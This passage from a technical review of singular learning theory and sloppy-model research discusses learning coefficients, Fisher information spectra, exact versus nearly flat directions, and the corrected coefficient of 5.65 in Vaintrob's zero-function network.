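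The assumption of an S-shaped curve is important because it forces the capacity to level off eventually, whereas under the sloppy loss above the capacity would rise steadily over ten or more powers of ten. Chen and colleagues report similar estimates from a polynomial fit, which does not force a plateau. For AllCNN and the LSTM, the capacity did not level off within the range of the data.

They argue that learning capacity equals $\lambda$ in the limit. This is true of Bayesian prediction, but they trained their networks with ordinary gradient descent. When they sampled with SGLD instead, the estimates were much higher and the curves noisier. Each of their figures is therefore best treated as an effective parameter count for one training method at one sample size.

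### Changing the temperature instead

Varying the inverse temperature $\beta$ on a fixed dataset, as the LLC estimator allows, takes less compute than retraining 100 networks for each sample size. The two methods are not quite the same. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* notes that the estimate depends on the number of samples as well as on $\beta$. LaMont and Wiggins considered both methods and preferred to vary the sample size, because only $\beta = 1$ is ordinary Bayesian inference and the average energy at other temperatures is no longer a prediction loss. They acknowledge that $\beta$ is more convenient to compute with, since it varies continuously.

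The general rule for changes in temperature is simple. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, writes it as

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(f, \ell),$$

where $f$ is any quantity one can average over the posterior and $\ell$ is the total log-likelihood. Samples at one temperature thus predict how every average would respond to a slight change in temperature. If $f$ is the loss, the rule gives the link between learning capacity and variance.

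Plummer recommends choosing an $f$ that depends only on the model's predictions, so that the redundant directions can't affect the result. For example, in a mixture of two bell curves centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, the sign of $\mu$ makes no difference to the predictions, so $|\mu|$ is a suitable $f$. In three small singular models, including a neural network, such quantities fluctuated most at the temperatures where the posterior's structure changed.

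Watanabe's theory has a second constant besides $\lambda$, the singular fluctuation $\nu$, which sets the average gap between training and test loss at $2\nu/n$. An earlier paper, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025), mistakenly equates $\nu$ with half the variance of the total log-likelihood. In fact, $\nu$ is half the sum of the variances for individual examples. The proof treats the two as equal, which ignores the covariances between examples.

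In a regular model with one parameter, for example, the variances of the losses on individual examples add up to about 1, and half of that is the correct value, $\nu = 1/2$. The variance of the total loss is only $1/2$, because the parameter's effects on different examples largely cancel near the best fit, so halving it would wrongly give $\nu = 1/4$. The variance of the total loss does give the learning capacity, but in a singular model the learning capacity generally differs from $\nu$.

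### Dead directions

*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) shows how to find a direction's contribution to $\lambda$ from the rate at which the Fisher information vanishes near a singular point. The method needs no retraining or sampling. It connects the Fisher information, the main tool of sloppy-model research, with $\lambda$, the central quantity of singular learning theory.

Start where the model matches the truth and move a distance $t$ in some direction. Suppose the KL divergence grows as $t^{2k}$ for a whole number $k$, so that $k = 1$ is ordinary quadratic growth. For small changes, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change in the predictions, so the predictions themselves change as $t^k$. Their rate of change is then proportional to $t^{k-1}$. The FIM measures the square of that rate, so along this direction it behaves as

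$$\text{Fisher information} \propto t^{2(k-1)}.$$

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $\alpha = 2(k-1)$. Measuring the slope gives $k = 1 + \alpha/2$, and the direction contributes $1/(2k)$ to $\lambda$. Shirodkar calls a direction dead if the Fisher information along it falls to zero at the singular point.

A simple example is a Gaussian with mean $\theta^2$ and variance 1, where the true mean is zero. The KL divergence is $\frac{1}{2}\theta^4$, so $k = 2$. The Fisher information is $4\theta^2$, which is 0.04 at $\theta = 0.1$ and 0.0004 at $\theta = 0.01$. Making $\theta$ ten times smaller reduces the Fisher information a hundredfold, so the log-log slope is 2 and the contribution to $\lambda$ is $1/4$. The $b$ direction of $a^2 + b^4$ also contributes $1/4$, for the same reason.

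Shirodkar also tested the rule numerically. In a linear network with a known contribution of 0.25, the measured slope was 1.96 ± 0.07, which gives an estimated contribution of 0.253. Results for Gaussian mixtures agreed with the theory to within a few per cent.

The slope distinguishes dead directions from sloppy ones. In the twelve-eigenvalue example, the Fisher information along the sloppiest direction is $10^{-11}$ at every distance, so the slope is zero, $k = 1$, and the direction contributes the full $1/2$. Along a dead direction, the predictions never change, so the Fisher information is zero everywhere and there is no slope to measure.

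Finite precision limits this method too. Suppose a Gaussian model has the loss $10^{-6}b^2 + b^4$, with the two terms coming from separate outputs. Its Fisher information is $2 \times 10^{-6} + 8b^2$. Between $b = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$, the log-log slope is almost exactly 2, which wrongly suggests a contribution of $1/4$. The correct contribution, $1/2$, becomes apparent only below about $b = 0.0005$, where the constant term dominates and the curve levels off.

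The contribution of one direction can also understate the full coefficient. For the loss $a^2b^2$, growth along the diagonal is proportional to the fourth power of distance, which suggests a coefficient of $1/4$, but $\lambda$ at the origin is $1/2$. Shirodkar's basic theorem excludes this case because the lines of minima cross at the origin, though a later extension covers such crossings. He also gives a two-parameter model without a crossing in which the direction across the minima yields $1/6$, while the full local coefficient is $1/2$.

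Trained networks are harder to test. In the controlled tests, the experimenter knows where the singular point is and sets the distance $t$ from it, but during training both are unknown. The usual estimate of the Fisher information also depends on the network's errors, so all the eigenvalues can shrink together as the network learns. Shirodkar warns that the result may be a straight line with the wrong slope, so a good fit alone can't confirm the exponent.

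## Are the flat directions of neural networks exactly flat or nearly flat?

Some flat directions in a neural network are exactly flat, but it is disputed whether the rest are exactly or only nearly flat. Singular learning theory attributes a low learning coefficient to a singularity, where the loss is exactly degenerate. Vaintrob objects that tiny imperfections would destroy most singularities in real networks. He also argues that even a perfect singularity would control learning only with impossibly large datasets. His main example for the second objection contained an error, and correcting it weakens the argument but does not refute it.

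### Symmetries and spare neurons

The ReLU rescaling described earlier gives every hidden neuron one exactly flat direction. These are a small minority of all directions, since a layer of 1,000 neurons fed by another 1,000 has a million weights but only 1,000 rescalings.

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. A swap is a discrete jump, so it produces extra copies of each minimum but no flat direction. Flat directions appear where copies meet, which happens when two neurons have identical incoming weights. Only the sum of their outgoing weights then affects the output, so one can rise while the other falls by the same amount.

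Spare neurons can also create flat directions. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani) studies networks with more hidden neurons than the true function needs. When a spare neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output. But this flatness is exact only if a smaller network of the same kind reproduces the true distribution perfectly, which is hard to believe of language or photographs.

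Measured spectra can't show how much of the flatness is exact. Furman, a researcher in singular learning theory, said from memory that around 90% of the Hessian eigenvalues in real models are zero. But single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so an eigenvalue $10^{10}$ times smaller than the largest can't be distinguished from zero.

The theory also has a technical difficulty with ReLU networks, because Hironaka's theorem requires a loss with a convergent power series. *neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, treats this difficulty as unimportant. One can study a smooth activation such as GELU instead, but GELU networks lack the rescaling symmetry.

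### How a small mismatch removes an exact zero

A small change in the target can turn an exactly flat direction into a nearly flat one. For example, a single neuron might have output $a\tanh(bx)$, where $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and be trained to output zero. At $a = 0$, the weight $b$ has no effect on the output, so the loss is exactly flat in $b$. If the target instead contains a small signal, $0.001\tanh(x)$, the best setting becomes $a = 0.001$, $b = 1$. With unit noise, the curvature in $b$ there is about $10^{-7}$, and it takes roughly ten million examples to detect.

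In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that flat directions are normally only nearly flat. A nontrivial singularity requires many coefficients of the loss to be zero at once, so almost any small change to the loss destroys it. Real networks introduce such changes when they approximate smooth functions with sums of sigmoids, replace continuous waves with discrete ones and round their numbers. He expects the learning coefficient with infinite data to be that of a regular model, apart from small corrections for the architecture's symmetries.

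He compares asking which singularity controls a task to asking for the polynomial degree of a general continuous function. Polynomials can approximate the function as closely as one likes, but the function has no degree.

This argument is strong for infinite data but weak for ordinary datasets. With a million examples, the neuron above behaves almost exactly as if the singularity were real. Vaintrob accepts that an approximate singular model might describe learning well over some range of sample sizes. But he rejects assuming this by default, because in the worst case the number of samples needed to guarantee the theory's prediction is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

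### Learning the zero function

Vaintrob's essay *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* (2026) gives the theory an easier case, with a singularity that is perfect by construction. A network with one input and 128 hidden neurons,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{128} a_j \tanh(b_j x),$$

has to output zero for every $x$. It has 256 parameters and no biases. The inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, and the loss is the average of $f(x)^2$. Where all the weights are zero, every second derivative of the loss is zero too, so the Hessian gives no information about its shape.

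Vaintrob writes $f$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials of increasing degree that are orthogonal for normally distributed inputs. The loss then becomes a plain sum of squares,

$$L = \sum_k c_k^2,$$

where $c_k$ is the amount of the $k$th polynomial in $f$. He calls these components modes. Because tanh is an odd function, only odd values of $k$ occur.

The modes shrink quickly. For random networks with incoming weights between −1 and 1, $c_k^2$ falls roughly as $e^{-\pi\sqrt{k}}$. The rate depends on the distance from the real line to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh becomes infinite. That distance is $\pi/2$, and squaring the coefficients doubles the decay rate to $\pi$.

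A loss well below $1/n$ is hard to detect with $n$ examples, so mode $k$ has little effect until $n$ reaches about $e^{\pi\sqrt{k}}$. This is 23 examples for the first mode, 12,000 for the ninth and 6.6 million for the 25th. The number of detectable odd modes is therefore about $(\log n)^2/2\pi^2$. Each can add at most $1/2$ to $\hat\lambda$, which gives the following rough limits.

| Examples | Detectable odd modes | Upper limit on $\hat\lambda$ |
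|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| $10^6$ | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| $10^9$ | 22 | 11 |
| $10^{12}$ | 39 | 19 |
| $10^{22}$ | 130 | 65 |

Vaintrob gave the true learning coefficient as 64. If all 128 outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights are free, and each constrained outgoing weight contributes $1/2$. By the count above, it would take at least about $7 \times 10^{21}$ examples for $\hat\lambda$ to reach 64. He concluded that the singular limit can't be reached at any realistic scale, so the singularity alone can't explain the degeneracy, even in a network this small.

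The count also suggests that $\hat\lambda$ would grow as $(\log n)^2$ if every detectable mode contributed its full share. The free energy accumulates $\hat\lambda$ over all scales, so it would grow as $(\log n)^3$, whereas in the singular limit it is linear in $\log n$. Vaintrob ran a sampling experiment, varying the inverse temperature instead of the sample size, and found that $\hat\lambda$ grew roughly as $(\log n)^2$. He warned that sampling at low temperatures is hard to get right and that the measurement might be flawed.

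### The learning coefficient is about 5.65

The figure of 64 was wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out in a comment that the known upper bound is far lower. Vaintrob agreed that he had misremembered the result but thought his main point still held.

Kurumadani's paper has a counting rule that gives the correct value of $\lambda$. For a network with one input and one output that learns the zero function, one adds up the powers that appear in the Taylor series of the activation function, starting with the smallest, as long as the sum does not exceed the number of incoming weights. At most one power is counted per outgoing weight. If the next power is too large to fit within the sum, the fraction of it that fits is counted. The number of powers counted, including any fraction, is $2\lambda$.

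The series for tanh is $z - z^3/3 + 2z^5/15 - \dots$, so the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With a budget of 128, the first eleven items cost 121. The remaining 7 buys $7/23$ of the twelfth, which costs 23. So

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(11 + \frac{7}{23}\right) = \frac{11}{2} + \frac{7}{46} \approx 5.65.$$

In general, the rule gives only an upper bound. For the linear network with two 100-by-100 matrices discussed earlier, it gives 5,000, while the exact value is 3,750. But for a single input and evenly spaced exponents, as here, it agrees with an exact result that Aoyagi published in 2009. The proof assumes that inputs stay within a bounded range. Cutting the normal distribution off at ten standard deviations would satisfy this assumption without making a detectable difference in any real dataset.

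### One hierarchy of modes, two effects

The coefficient is low for the same reason that $\hat\lambda$ grows slowly, namely that high powers of $x$ are hard for this network to produce. When the incoming weights are small, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{m\ \mathrm{odd}} t_m\, g_m\, x^m, \qquad g_m = \sum_j a_j b_j^m,$$

where $t_m$ are the Taylor coefficients of tanh. Keeping the output within $\delta$ of zero requires every $g_m$ to be small. One way is to leave the incoming weights alone and hold all 128 outgoing weights close to zero. Each one reduces the available volume by a factor of $\delta$, for a total of $\delta^{128}$.

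A much larger volume is available if the incoming weights shrink too. Shrinking all of them to size $s$ costs a factor of $s^{128}$, but $g_m$ then shrinks as $s^m$, so the high-order terms drop below $\delta$ without any further adjustment. Each lower-order term still costs a factor of $\delta/s^m$. Writing $s = \delta^\theta$, the total volume is $\delta^E$ with

$$E = 128\,\theta + \sum_{\substack{m\ \mathrm{odd} \\ m < 1/\theta}} (1 - m\theta).$$

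The exponent is lowest at $\theta = 1/23$, where $E = 11 + 7/23$. The loss is of order $\delta^2$, so the counting rule gives $\lambda = E/2$.

The local learning coefficient does equal 64 at other points, where all the outgoing weights are zero and the incoming weights are nonzero and differ in size. Near such a point, the loss is quadratic in the outgoing weights, with 128 positive curvatures, which gives a coefficient of 64. The global coefficient is the lowest local coefficient, which is 5.65 at the origin.

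Such a point has both kinds of flatness. The 128 directions that change only the incoming weights are exactly flat. The curvatures of the other 128 decay at least about as fast as the modes, and the smallest is below $10^{-15}$, so most of these directions are nearly flat. The spectrum is sloppy in that it covers many orders of magnitude, but the modes aren't evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The first and third differ in size by a factor of ten, and the 99th and 101st by only 1.4.

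The correction affects Vaintrob's conclusion. His upper bound on $\hat\lambda$ passes 5.65 at roughly three million examples, so beyond that it no longer rules out reaching the singular limit. It also doesn't show that $\hat\lambda$ has levelled off by then, since the actual value may still be below the bound.

The original conclusion holds again for much wider networks. The counting rule gives a $\lambda$ of approximately half the square root of the width, so a network with 10,000 hidden neurons has $\lambda = 50$. By the same mode count, $\hat\lambda$ would need at least about $2 \times 10^{19}$ examples to reach 50. The conclusion also holds for the local coefficient of 64 at a typical solution of the original network, which matters because researchers estimate local coefficients near checkpoints.

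### Linear networks and other activation functions

Vaintrob claimed that his conclusion applies to any analytic activation function. Gerraty replied with a linear network, whose output is $\left(\sum_j a_j b_j\right)x$. This network can only multiply its input by a number, however many hidden neurons it has. Its learning coefficient is $1/2$ at any width, and a few examples are enough to detect its only mode. Gerraty added that the coefficient Aoyagi derived for a version with a softmax output is also independent of width.

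The values below show how much the activation function matters under the counting rule, for a network with 128 hidden neurons learning the zero function. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU.

| Activation function | Powers in its Taylor series | Items bought | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity (linear network) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| tanh | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 11.30 | 5.65 |
| swish | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 11.77 | at most 5.89 |
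| $e^z - 1$ | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 15.50 | 7.75 |

Gerraty's example refutes the general claim, and Vaintrob conceded that linear networks have a much lower coefficient. Vaintrob had already exempted highly symmetric tasks on linear models, shallow quadratic models, and models with around 20 parameters or fewer in his essay. He accepts that $\hat\lambda$ can measure the geometry of a singularity in all of these cases.

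The implications of the tanh example for the networks people use are less clear. Vaintrob expects more complicated data and deeper networks to widen the gap between the singular prediction and reality. In a deep network, for instance, later layers can correct errors made by earlier ones. A solution that would have a high loss in a shallow network can then have a loss so low that no feasible dataset could distinguish it from a singular minimum, though it isn't singular. But he notes that functions with corners, such as ReLU, have less extreme spectra than tanh, so the sample sizes calculated above don't apply to ReLU networks.

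### Singular values without a gap

Vaintrob makes a separate argument in an earlier essay, based on the matrices inside trained networks. Suppose a two-layer linear network has to learn a fixed matrix $W$ as a product of two thinner ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of training large models with fewer resources, does something similar. The Bayesian solution depends only on the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions.

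Singular learning theory gives a clear prediction when some singular values are exactly zero and the others are large enough to detect easily from the data. For example, a network with a layer of 200 hidden neurons might learn a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 200 nonzero singular values. If the dataset is too small for us to detect any of the 200, we would treat them all as zero, and Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks gives $\lambda = 95{,}000$. If we can detect 100 of them, the formula gives 138,750, and if we can detect all 200, it gives 180,000.

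Each of these figures should describe a plateau in $\hat\lambda$ if a wide gap separates the detectable singular values from the rest. Vaintrob reports that real weight matrices have no such gap. Most of their singular values follow a power law, $s_i \approx i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. Near the hundredth value, neighbours differ by less than half a per cent. The singular values therefore become detectable one after another as the dataset grows, and at no range of sample sizes does it make sense to treat the first 100 as large and the others as zero.

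He concludes that truncating the power law gives the wrong free energy at every sample size, and even the wrong rate of growth, but he omits the calculation. He acknowledges that the conclusion could fail if the important contribution comes from singular values outside the power law, or if factorising one matrix is a poor model of how a whole network learns.

The argument does not support the sloppy-model view as it stands. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the first singular value is only about eight times the 200th, whereas a sloppy spectrum covers many orders of magnitude. Some directions also remain exactly flat, because inserting any invertible 200-by-200 matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves their product unchanged. This makes 40,000 of the 400,000 directions exactly flat even when the data are sufficient to detect every singular value, which is why the last coefficient is 180,000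 rather than 200,000.

### Modular addition and neurons as random samples

The same essay also uses networks trained with squared error on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Other researchers had analysed this task with mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces a system of many interacting parts with the average behaviour of one part. Their theory predicts that the incoming weights of each hidden neuron are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. No neuron computes the answer alone, but the errors of many neurons average out, so the output is approximately correct.

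To a first approximation, the free energy is then a certain amount per neuron. Vaintrob argues that this amount comes from the number of ways to choose the neurons' weights, not from a basin around any one singular solution. Experiments confirmed the predicted distribution of weights. In an idealised version, the theory holds as long as the number of examples is less than exponential in the number of neurons, so singular behaviour would emerge only with more examples than that.

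He adds that the leading term is a numerical integral over the distribution of neurons and isn't rational, whereas every learning coefficient is. No experiment could test this difference directly, since there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any measured value. The testable differences are in how the free energy grows with the number of neurons and with the amount of data.

This is better evidence than the zero-function example in one respect, because the network learns something and the theory makes detailed predictions that experiments have checked. But it concerns one artificial task in wide networks. When a network has few neurons, the errors average out less well and the theory needs correction terms.

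### Effective losses

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet propose that $\hat\lambda$ describes a simplified loss rather than the true one, which would let it keep a geometric interpretation when data is finite. They start with a table of the probabilities that each possible continuation follows each possible piece of text, then use a singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns they call modes.

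In the simplest case, a phrase always has the same continuation, and that continuation never appears after anything else. The pair forms one mode, whose singular value is the square root of the phrase's probability. A phrase that occurs once in a million samples has a singular value of 0.001. Chen and Murfet construct the effective distribution by dropping the modes whose singular values are below a cutoff and taking the closest distribution that uses only the remaining modes. The effective loss is the training loss with this distribution in place of the true one.

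Their main theorem bounds how much this changes the estimate. Let $A$ be the largest difference the change makes to the gradient of the population loss, and $B$ the largest difference it makes to the loss itself. If $\hat\lambda'$ is the estimate for the effective loss, and with a constant step size and enough data, then approximately

$$|\hat\lambda - \hat\lambda'| \le \frac{n\beta\, Q A}{\gamma/(n\beta) - M} + 2n\beta B.$$

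Here $Q$ bounds the slope of the loss and $M$ bounds its curvature in the region the sampler visits. If the network hardly responds to the rare modes, $A$ and $B$ are small, and the sampler behaves almost the same on either loss. Raising the resolution $n\beta$ loosens the bound, so rarer modes must be included to keep it tight. In this sense, the inverse temperature sets how much detail of the data the estimate covers.

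The theorem requires $M$ to be less than $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which may not hold in practice. Experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, used $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, so the curvature must stay below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite an image classifier whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 150. They suggest halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$, which would raise the limit to 120.

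Their proposal answers the argument from small mismatches well. In the single-neuron example, dropping the faint signal $0.001\tanh(x)$ restores the exact singularity, and a sampler at ordinary resolution can't detect the change. The proposal may also explain why estimates are sensible at checkpoints that aren't minima of the true loss, because a checkpoint may be a minimum of a loss that includes only the patterns the network has learned.

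The proposal doesn't refute the zero-function argument. The target there is already zero, so there are no rare patterns to remove, and the effective loss is the true loss. $\hat\lambda$ still changes with resolution, because the small modes belong to the network's output and not to the data. Vaintrob also thinks the paper addresses a different problem. The theorem shows only that the estimates for the two losses are close, not that the effective loss of a real language model has singularities.

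### What a scan over resolutions would show

Measuring $\hat\lambda$ at many resolutions would test these accounts directly. If every direction is either stiff or exactly flat, $\hat\lambda$ should level off once the sampler resolves the stiff ones. If the spectrum is sloppy and evenly spaced, $\hat\lambda$ should rise linearly with $\log(n\beta)$. In the zero-function network, $\hat\lambda$ should rise faster than linearly with $\log(n\beta)$ and then level off at 5.65.

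As the twelve-parameter example showed, a plateau rules out curvatures only in the range that the scan covers. Growth over some range shows only that the singular limit hasn't been reached within that range, though it may still be reached beyond it.

Few such measurements exist. In Vaintrob's run on the zero function, $\hat\lambda$ grew without reaching a plateau. Repeating the run would be more useful now, because the corrected coefficient puts the predicted plateau low enough to look for. Vaintrob also states that $\hat\lambda$ does not level off even approximately in the regimes that interest researchers, but he gives no measurements to support this. Chen and Murfet wrote in 2025 that the effect of varying $\beta$ in transformers had not been well studied, beyond choosing settings that make the sampler work.

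The closest substitute is the retraining study by Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, in which learning capacity had not levelled off for two of the six networks. They assumed an S-shaped curve and used ordinary training, so their results are only indirect evidence about $\hat\lambda$.

Vaintrob expects singularities to matter at fairly coarse resolutions and in small parts of a network, such as the few wave-like components that a network uses for modular addition. They would become noticeable only after accounting for the gradual growth due to everything else. A scan of the whole network could therefore rise steadily even if one part had a plateau.

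The sampler can also produce a false plateau. Higher resolution requires smaller steps to keep the stiff directions stable, so the chain takes longer to spread along the nearly flat ones. If it stops too soon, those directions add too little to $\hat\lambda$, which then appears to level off. Researchers could check for this by running longer chains and by scanning the tanh network, where the correct plateau is known.

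## Does the degeneracy come from the data or from the architecture?

Both the data and the architecture contribute. If one corner pixel is black in every training image, the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing the predictions, so the data alone create exactly flat directions. If the pixel is faintly grey in a few images, those directions are nearly flat instead. The ReLU rescaling leaves the function unchanged on any data, so the flat directions it creates come from the architecture. Researchers dispute which source accounts for most of the flatness in trained networks.

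### Spectra of trained networks

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed exact Hessians for small networks. After training, part of the spectrum lay at or near zero, and the rest consisted of separate, larger eigenvalues that depended on the data. Replacing handwritten digits with random patterns changed the spectrum of the same architecture. An ordinary histogram can't show whether the smallest eigenvalues are exactly zero, because $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-10}$ fall into the same bar.

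Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, examined the small eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They continued training until the network classified every training image correctly and the loss was essentially zero, at which point the Hessian equals the FIM.

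The full FIM would have had about 73 billion entries, so they estimated it from 1,500 images. For each image and each class, they computed the gradient of the log-probability, which gave a matrix $A$ with 270,000 rows and 15,000 columns. The FIM is roughly $AA^\top/n$, where $n$ is the number of images, and the much smaller matrix $A^\top A/n$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues. The estimated spectrum stabilized quickly as they added images.

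About ten eigenvalues were large, one for each class. Below them came a long tail in which the density of eigenvalues was nearly proportional to $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue. The number of eigenvalues between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ is then proportional to

$$\int_{\mu_1}^{\mu_2}\frac{d\mu}{\mu} = \log\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1},$$

so there are as many between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ as between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. This is the sloppy spectrum of the biological models, but with thousands of directions instead of dozens. If 1,000 eigenvalues lie in each factor of ten, $\hat\lambda$ should rise by about 500 with every tenfold increase in resolution, for as long as the tail lasts.

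We can't tell from the estimate whether the remaining directions are exactly flat. A matrix built from 15,000 gradients has at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so the other 255,000 are zero whatever the true curvature. Bauer and colleagues expect true zeros in networks with more parameters than examples. But each of the 50,000 images has nine independent class probabilities, which makes 450,000 predictions. This network has only 270,000 parameters, so the number of parameters doesn't by itself force any true eigenvalue to be zero.

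### A tail that emerges during training

Bauer and colleagues found that the $1/\mu$ tail emerged during training, as the number of moderate eigenvalues fell and the number of tiny ones grew. They then trained the same architecture on the same images with shuffled labels. The network again reached zero loss, but this time the spectrum gained moderate and large eigenvalues and lost some of the smallest ones. Since only the labels differed, neither the architecture nor the images can fully explain the tail.

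Part of the shift towards zero may simply reflect growing confidence. In a two-class network that gives one class probability $p$, each image contributes

$$p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top$$

to the FIM, where $z$ is the network's output before it becomes a probability. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.0001 when $p = 0.9999$. If a network becomes much more confident about some images than others, its eigenvalues spread out even if the gradients $\nabla z$ stay the same. The network with shuffled labels also became confident, so this can't easily explain why its spectrum moved in the opposite direction. A comparison at equal confidence would show how much of the difference remains.

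Mao (2025), in *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, reports a similar effect of labels in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. As the share of random labels rose from zero to 60%, the final spectrum of the empirical Fisher became less sloppy and its largest eigenvalues grew. The drop in sloppiness is better evidence than the growth in eigenvalues, because the empirical Fisher shrinks as the training errors vanish. Mao had to multiply the spectrum for clean labels by ten million to fit it on the same plot.

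Mao also found that the spectra of a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 looked qualitatively the same throughout training, which is harder to reconcile with a tail that emerges during training. The two findings may be compatible, because Mao plotted only the largest 3,000 or so eigenvalues, while Bauer and colleagues followed the density much further down. A spectrum can keep its general form, a steep drop and then a long tail, while thousands of eigenvalues become smaller. But any sloppiness present before training can't come from the labels, because they haven't yet affected the network.

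### From sloppy inputs to a sloppy network

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, attribute the eigenvalue decay to the inputs. They start from the input correlation matrix $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, whose large eigenvalues correspond to patterns that are strong across the dataset. For typical classification datasets, the eigenvalues drop sharply at first, followed by many small ones spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in the eigenvalues of the Hessian and the FIM of networks trained on such data.

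For a linear model with output $w \cdot x$ and unit noise, the FIM is exactly the input correlation matrix, because the gradient with respect to the weights is $x$. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. If the activations vary mostly along a few directions, so do the gradients.

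Yang and colleagues prove two bounds based on this, which Mao sets out in full. The first limits the trace of the FIM, which is the sum of its eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,I(w) \le 2ma^{2L}\;\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\;\prod_{j=0}^{L}\|w_j\|^2\;\sum_{j=0}^{L}\frac{1}{\|w_j\|^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of classes, $L$ the number of hidden layers, $a$ the steepest slope of the activation function and $\|w_j\|$ the size of the $j$th weight matrix. This bound limits the sum of the eigenvalues but not how they are spread out. The second bound applies to the correlation matrix of one layer's gradients. It limits that matrix's eigenvalues by the eigenvalues of the layer's activations, each repeated once for every neuron the layer feeds. With 600 such neurons, the bound decreases only once every 600 eigenvalues, and Mao acknowledges that it is loose. Yang and colleagues also observed that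 sloppy inputs lead to sloppy activations, but they could prove this only in special cases.

The case therefore rests mainly on experiments. The most informative of these used artificial 200-dimensional inputs whose $i$th correlation eigenvalue was proportional to $e^{-ci}$. The total variance stayed about the same as $c$ changed, and a randomly initialised network supplied the labels. The smallest input eigenvalue was 82% of the largest when $c = 0.001$, and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of the largest when $c = 0.1$.

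Networks trained on the first kind of data had spectra that dropped sharply after about 100 eigenvalues and then stayed flat. On the second kind, the eigenvalues kept falling by about three orders of magnitude. So the inputs affect the tail, but the initial drop needs another explanation, because it appeared even when the inputs varied almost equally in every direction.

Changing the architecture on fixed data made less difference. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers had similar spectra on handwritten digits, as did two kinds of convolutional network on photographs. However, the network's spectra don't always match the spectrum of the inputs. On the digits, the FIM's spectrum decayed at quite a different rate from those of the inputs and the Hessian.

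Yang and colleagues also counted the Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold proportional to $1/n$, the count that Chen, Chang and Chaudhari later compared with learning capacity. In a network with about 800,000 parameters, 2,429 eigenvalues (0.3%) were above the threshold. Yang and colleagues used the decay of the eigenvalues to prove that a network sorting digits into two groups would misclassify at most 32% of new examples. The actual error rate was about 9%, so the bound is loose, but most such bounds for deep networks are too weak to rule out random guessing.

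### Many networks on one thin manifold

A spectrum describes small changes around one network. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares whole training runs, using the networks' predictions rather than their parameters. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, optimiser, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, data augmentation and random starting weights. The architectures included fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer. Saving each network at about 70 points during training gave 151,407 models.

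Each model is a list of probabilities for 50,000 images and ten classes, which makes it a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues measured the distance between two models $p$ and $q$ as

$$d(p,q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)},$$

where $n$ runs over the $N$ images and $c$ over the classes. They then looked for a map with few dimensions that preserves these distances. Their method resembles principal component analysis, except that some dimensions subtract from the squared distance instead of adding to it. They scored each map by its "explained stress", which is 100% when the map reproduces every distance.

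Two dimensions explained about 71% of the stress, three explained 76% and fifty explained 98%. For 792 models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, three dimensions explained 84%. Even for a single configuration, runs from different starting weights did not share a small set of directions in weight space, so the training manifold is thin only in terms of what the networks predict.

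Training paths differed mainly by architecture, followed by optimiser and batch size. Architecture had a greater influence on test images, where networks of the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes. Network size mattered little. A residual network with 43.9 million parameters followed nearly the same path as one with 0.3 million, though the larger network got further along it in the same number of steps.

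It isn't clear that sloppy data cause this thinness. Mao and colleagues found that the training manifold stayed thin when they gave the images random labels. It was also thin for artificial inputs that varied equally in all directions, and its leading dimensions explained slightly more of the stress for these inputs than for sloppy ones. Sloppy inputs did help keep the manifold thin when the networks started from widely scattered predictions, because their training paths then merged quickly.

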